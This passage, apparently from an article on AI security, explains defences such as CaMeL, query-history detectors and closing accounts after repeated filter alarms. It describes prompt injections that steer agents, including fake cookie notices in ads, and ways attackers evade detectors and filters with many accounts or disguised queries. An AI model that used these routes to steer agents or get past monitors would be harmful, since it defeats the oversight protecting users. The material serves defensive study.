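The researchers' repair sends data between agents through a separate channel that planning models can't read. A fixed set of attacks had an average success rate of 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the repair. The repair is also a patch, but it closes the route that the injections took, regardless of their wording.

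The interpreter's tags can also be wrong. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) examines weaknesses of this kind. For instance, a program may change a value only if an untrusted email meets some condition. If the email doesn't meet the condition, the value can keep its "trusted" tag even though it depends on the email.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because the planning model has to write the whole program without seeing the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model wrote branches for many possible screens, about 40 per program. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defence, the protected agent solved 28% on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts.

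An attacker can't add steps to such a program but can influence which branch it takes. Programs often include a step for closing cookie notices, so a fake notice inside an advertisement can get the agent to click through to the attacker's website. Policies help little here, because the same click can close a notice or open a malicious page. Foerster and colleagues tried checking the page's code and using a second model as a check, but some of their attacks got past both.

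### Watching for the search

An attacker who can't see inside a model often has to send it many slightly different inputs to find one that works. Chen, Carlini and Wagner built a detector that looks for this pattern, described in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). It stores a numerical summary of every picture a user submits to a classifier, and compares each new picture with the 50 most similar earlier ones. If the average distance to those 50 is below a threshold, the provider closes the account. The researchers set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures.

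The attacker can open a new account and carry on, so the researchers counted how many accounts a successful attack would use up.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Accounts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates gradients from many queries | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Follows the boundary between two labels | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| Estimates gradients and disguises its queries | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |

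The last attack is adaptive and uses a neural network to make the queries look different from each other while keeping their labels. An attacker could also keep a single account by sending enough unrelated pictures to push the suspicious ones out of the detector's history. If the history held 10,000 pictures, this would have cost about $1,500 per successful attack at 2019 prices, compared with about $20 without the detector.

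Whether losing 97 accounts matters depends on what an account costs. A script can open hundreds if each needs only a free email address, but requiring a verified phone number or bank card makes each one more expensive. An attacker can also avoid detection entirely by sending only 50 queries from each account, though the attack with disguised queries would then need 268 accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) criticises the detector for catching only a small share of an attack's queries, which leaves it open to a persistent attacker with several accounts.

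The provider could pool all its users' histories, but harmless queries from different people would then match more often. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derive upper limits on how many attacks such detectors can catch and study the trade-off with false alarms.

Some attackers can avoid searching on the service by building the attack on a similar model of their own and submitting only the result. Such attacks fooled the unprotected classifier up to 74% of the time. Chen and colleagues added a form of adversarial training that reduced the figure to at most 16%, but errors on ordinary pictures rose from 7.8% to 14.6%.

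### Closing accounts on a chatbot

Providers of language models can count a filter's alarms in the same way. One alarm is weak evidence against a user, but several can be strong evidence. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless messages, about the rate for Anthropic's latest filter system, and the provider closes any account with five alarms in a month. If the filter's mistakes are independent, a harmless user who sends 1,000 messages a month has about a 1 in 5,800 chance of losing their account that month. Someone whose jailbreak attempts set off the filter 95% of the time would usually lose their account after five or six attempts.

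A filter's mistakes about one user aren't really independent. A toxicologist may set it off every week, so somebody should review these cases before closing the account. Closing accounts also doesn't stop an attacker who succeeds at the first try, which can happen if they develop a jailbreak on another company's model or copy one from the internet.

### What has to stay true

| Defence | It protects as long as | An attacker gets round it by |
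|---|---|---|
| Certificate | the attacker's change stays inside the stated set | making a different kind of change |
| CaMeL | the user is honest, planning models never read untrusted text, and the policies cover the harmful actions | reaching a planning model through another agent, or steering the program into a harmful branch |
| Query history | finding an attack takes many queries to this service, and accounts cost something | searching elsewhere, or using many cheap accounts |

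CaMeL probably relies on the most dependable conditions, because developers control most of them, including which model reads which text. A defence is less dependable if it works only for certain kinds of change or only when the attacker searches in certain places, because the attacker chooses both.

### Jailbreaks that only ask for information

All three approaches work better against harmful actions than against jailbreaks that only seek information. A bank can require a second confirmation for every large payment, regardless of what persuaded its AI assistant to make it. But when someone jailbreaks a chatbot to learn how to make a poison, the answer itself is harmful, and a chatbot has to show users its answers to be useful. The system has to recognise which answers are dangerous in order to withhold them and allow the rest.

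Tallam and Miller (2025) point out in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL also assumes the user's prompt is trustworthy, but in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. They suggest screening prompts and checking outputs, which again requires filters. Even when the user is honest, CaMeL guards less well against false information than against harmful actions. If someone asks for a summary of a web page, an injection can make the second model write a false one without triggering any action that a policy could block.

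Certificates are hard to apply to requests for harmful information because people can ask for the same thing in countless ways, and nobody has defined a perturbation set that contains them all. Closing an attacker's account may come too late, since a provider can't take back a recipe the way a bank can sometimes reverse a payment. Closing the account helps more when the attacker needs answers to many questions, because each question may set off another alarm before the attacker has learned enough.
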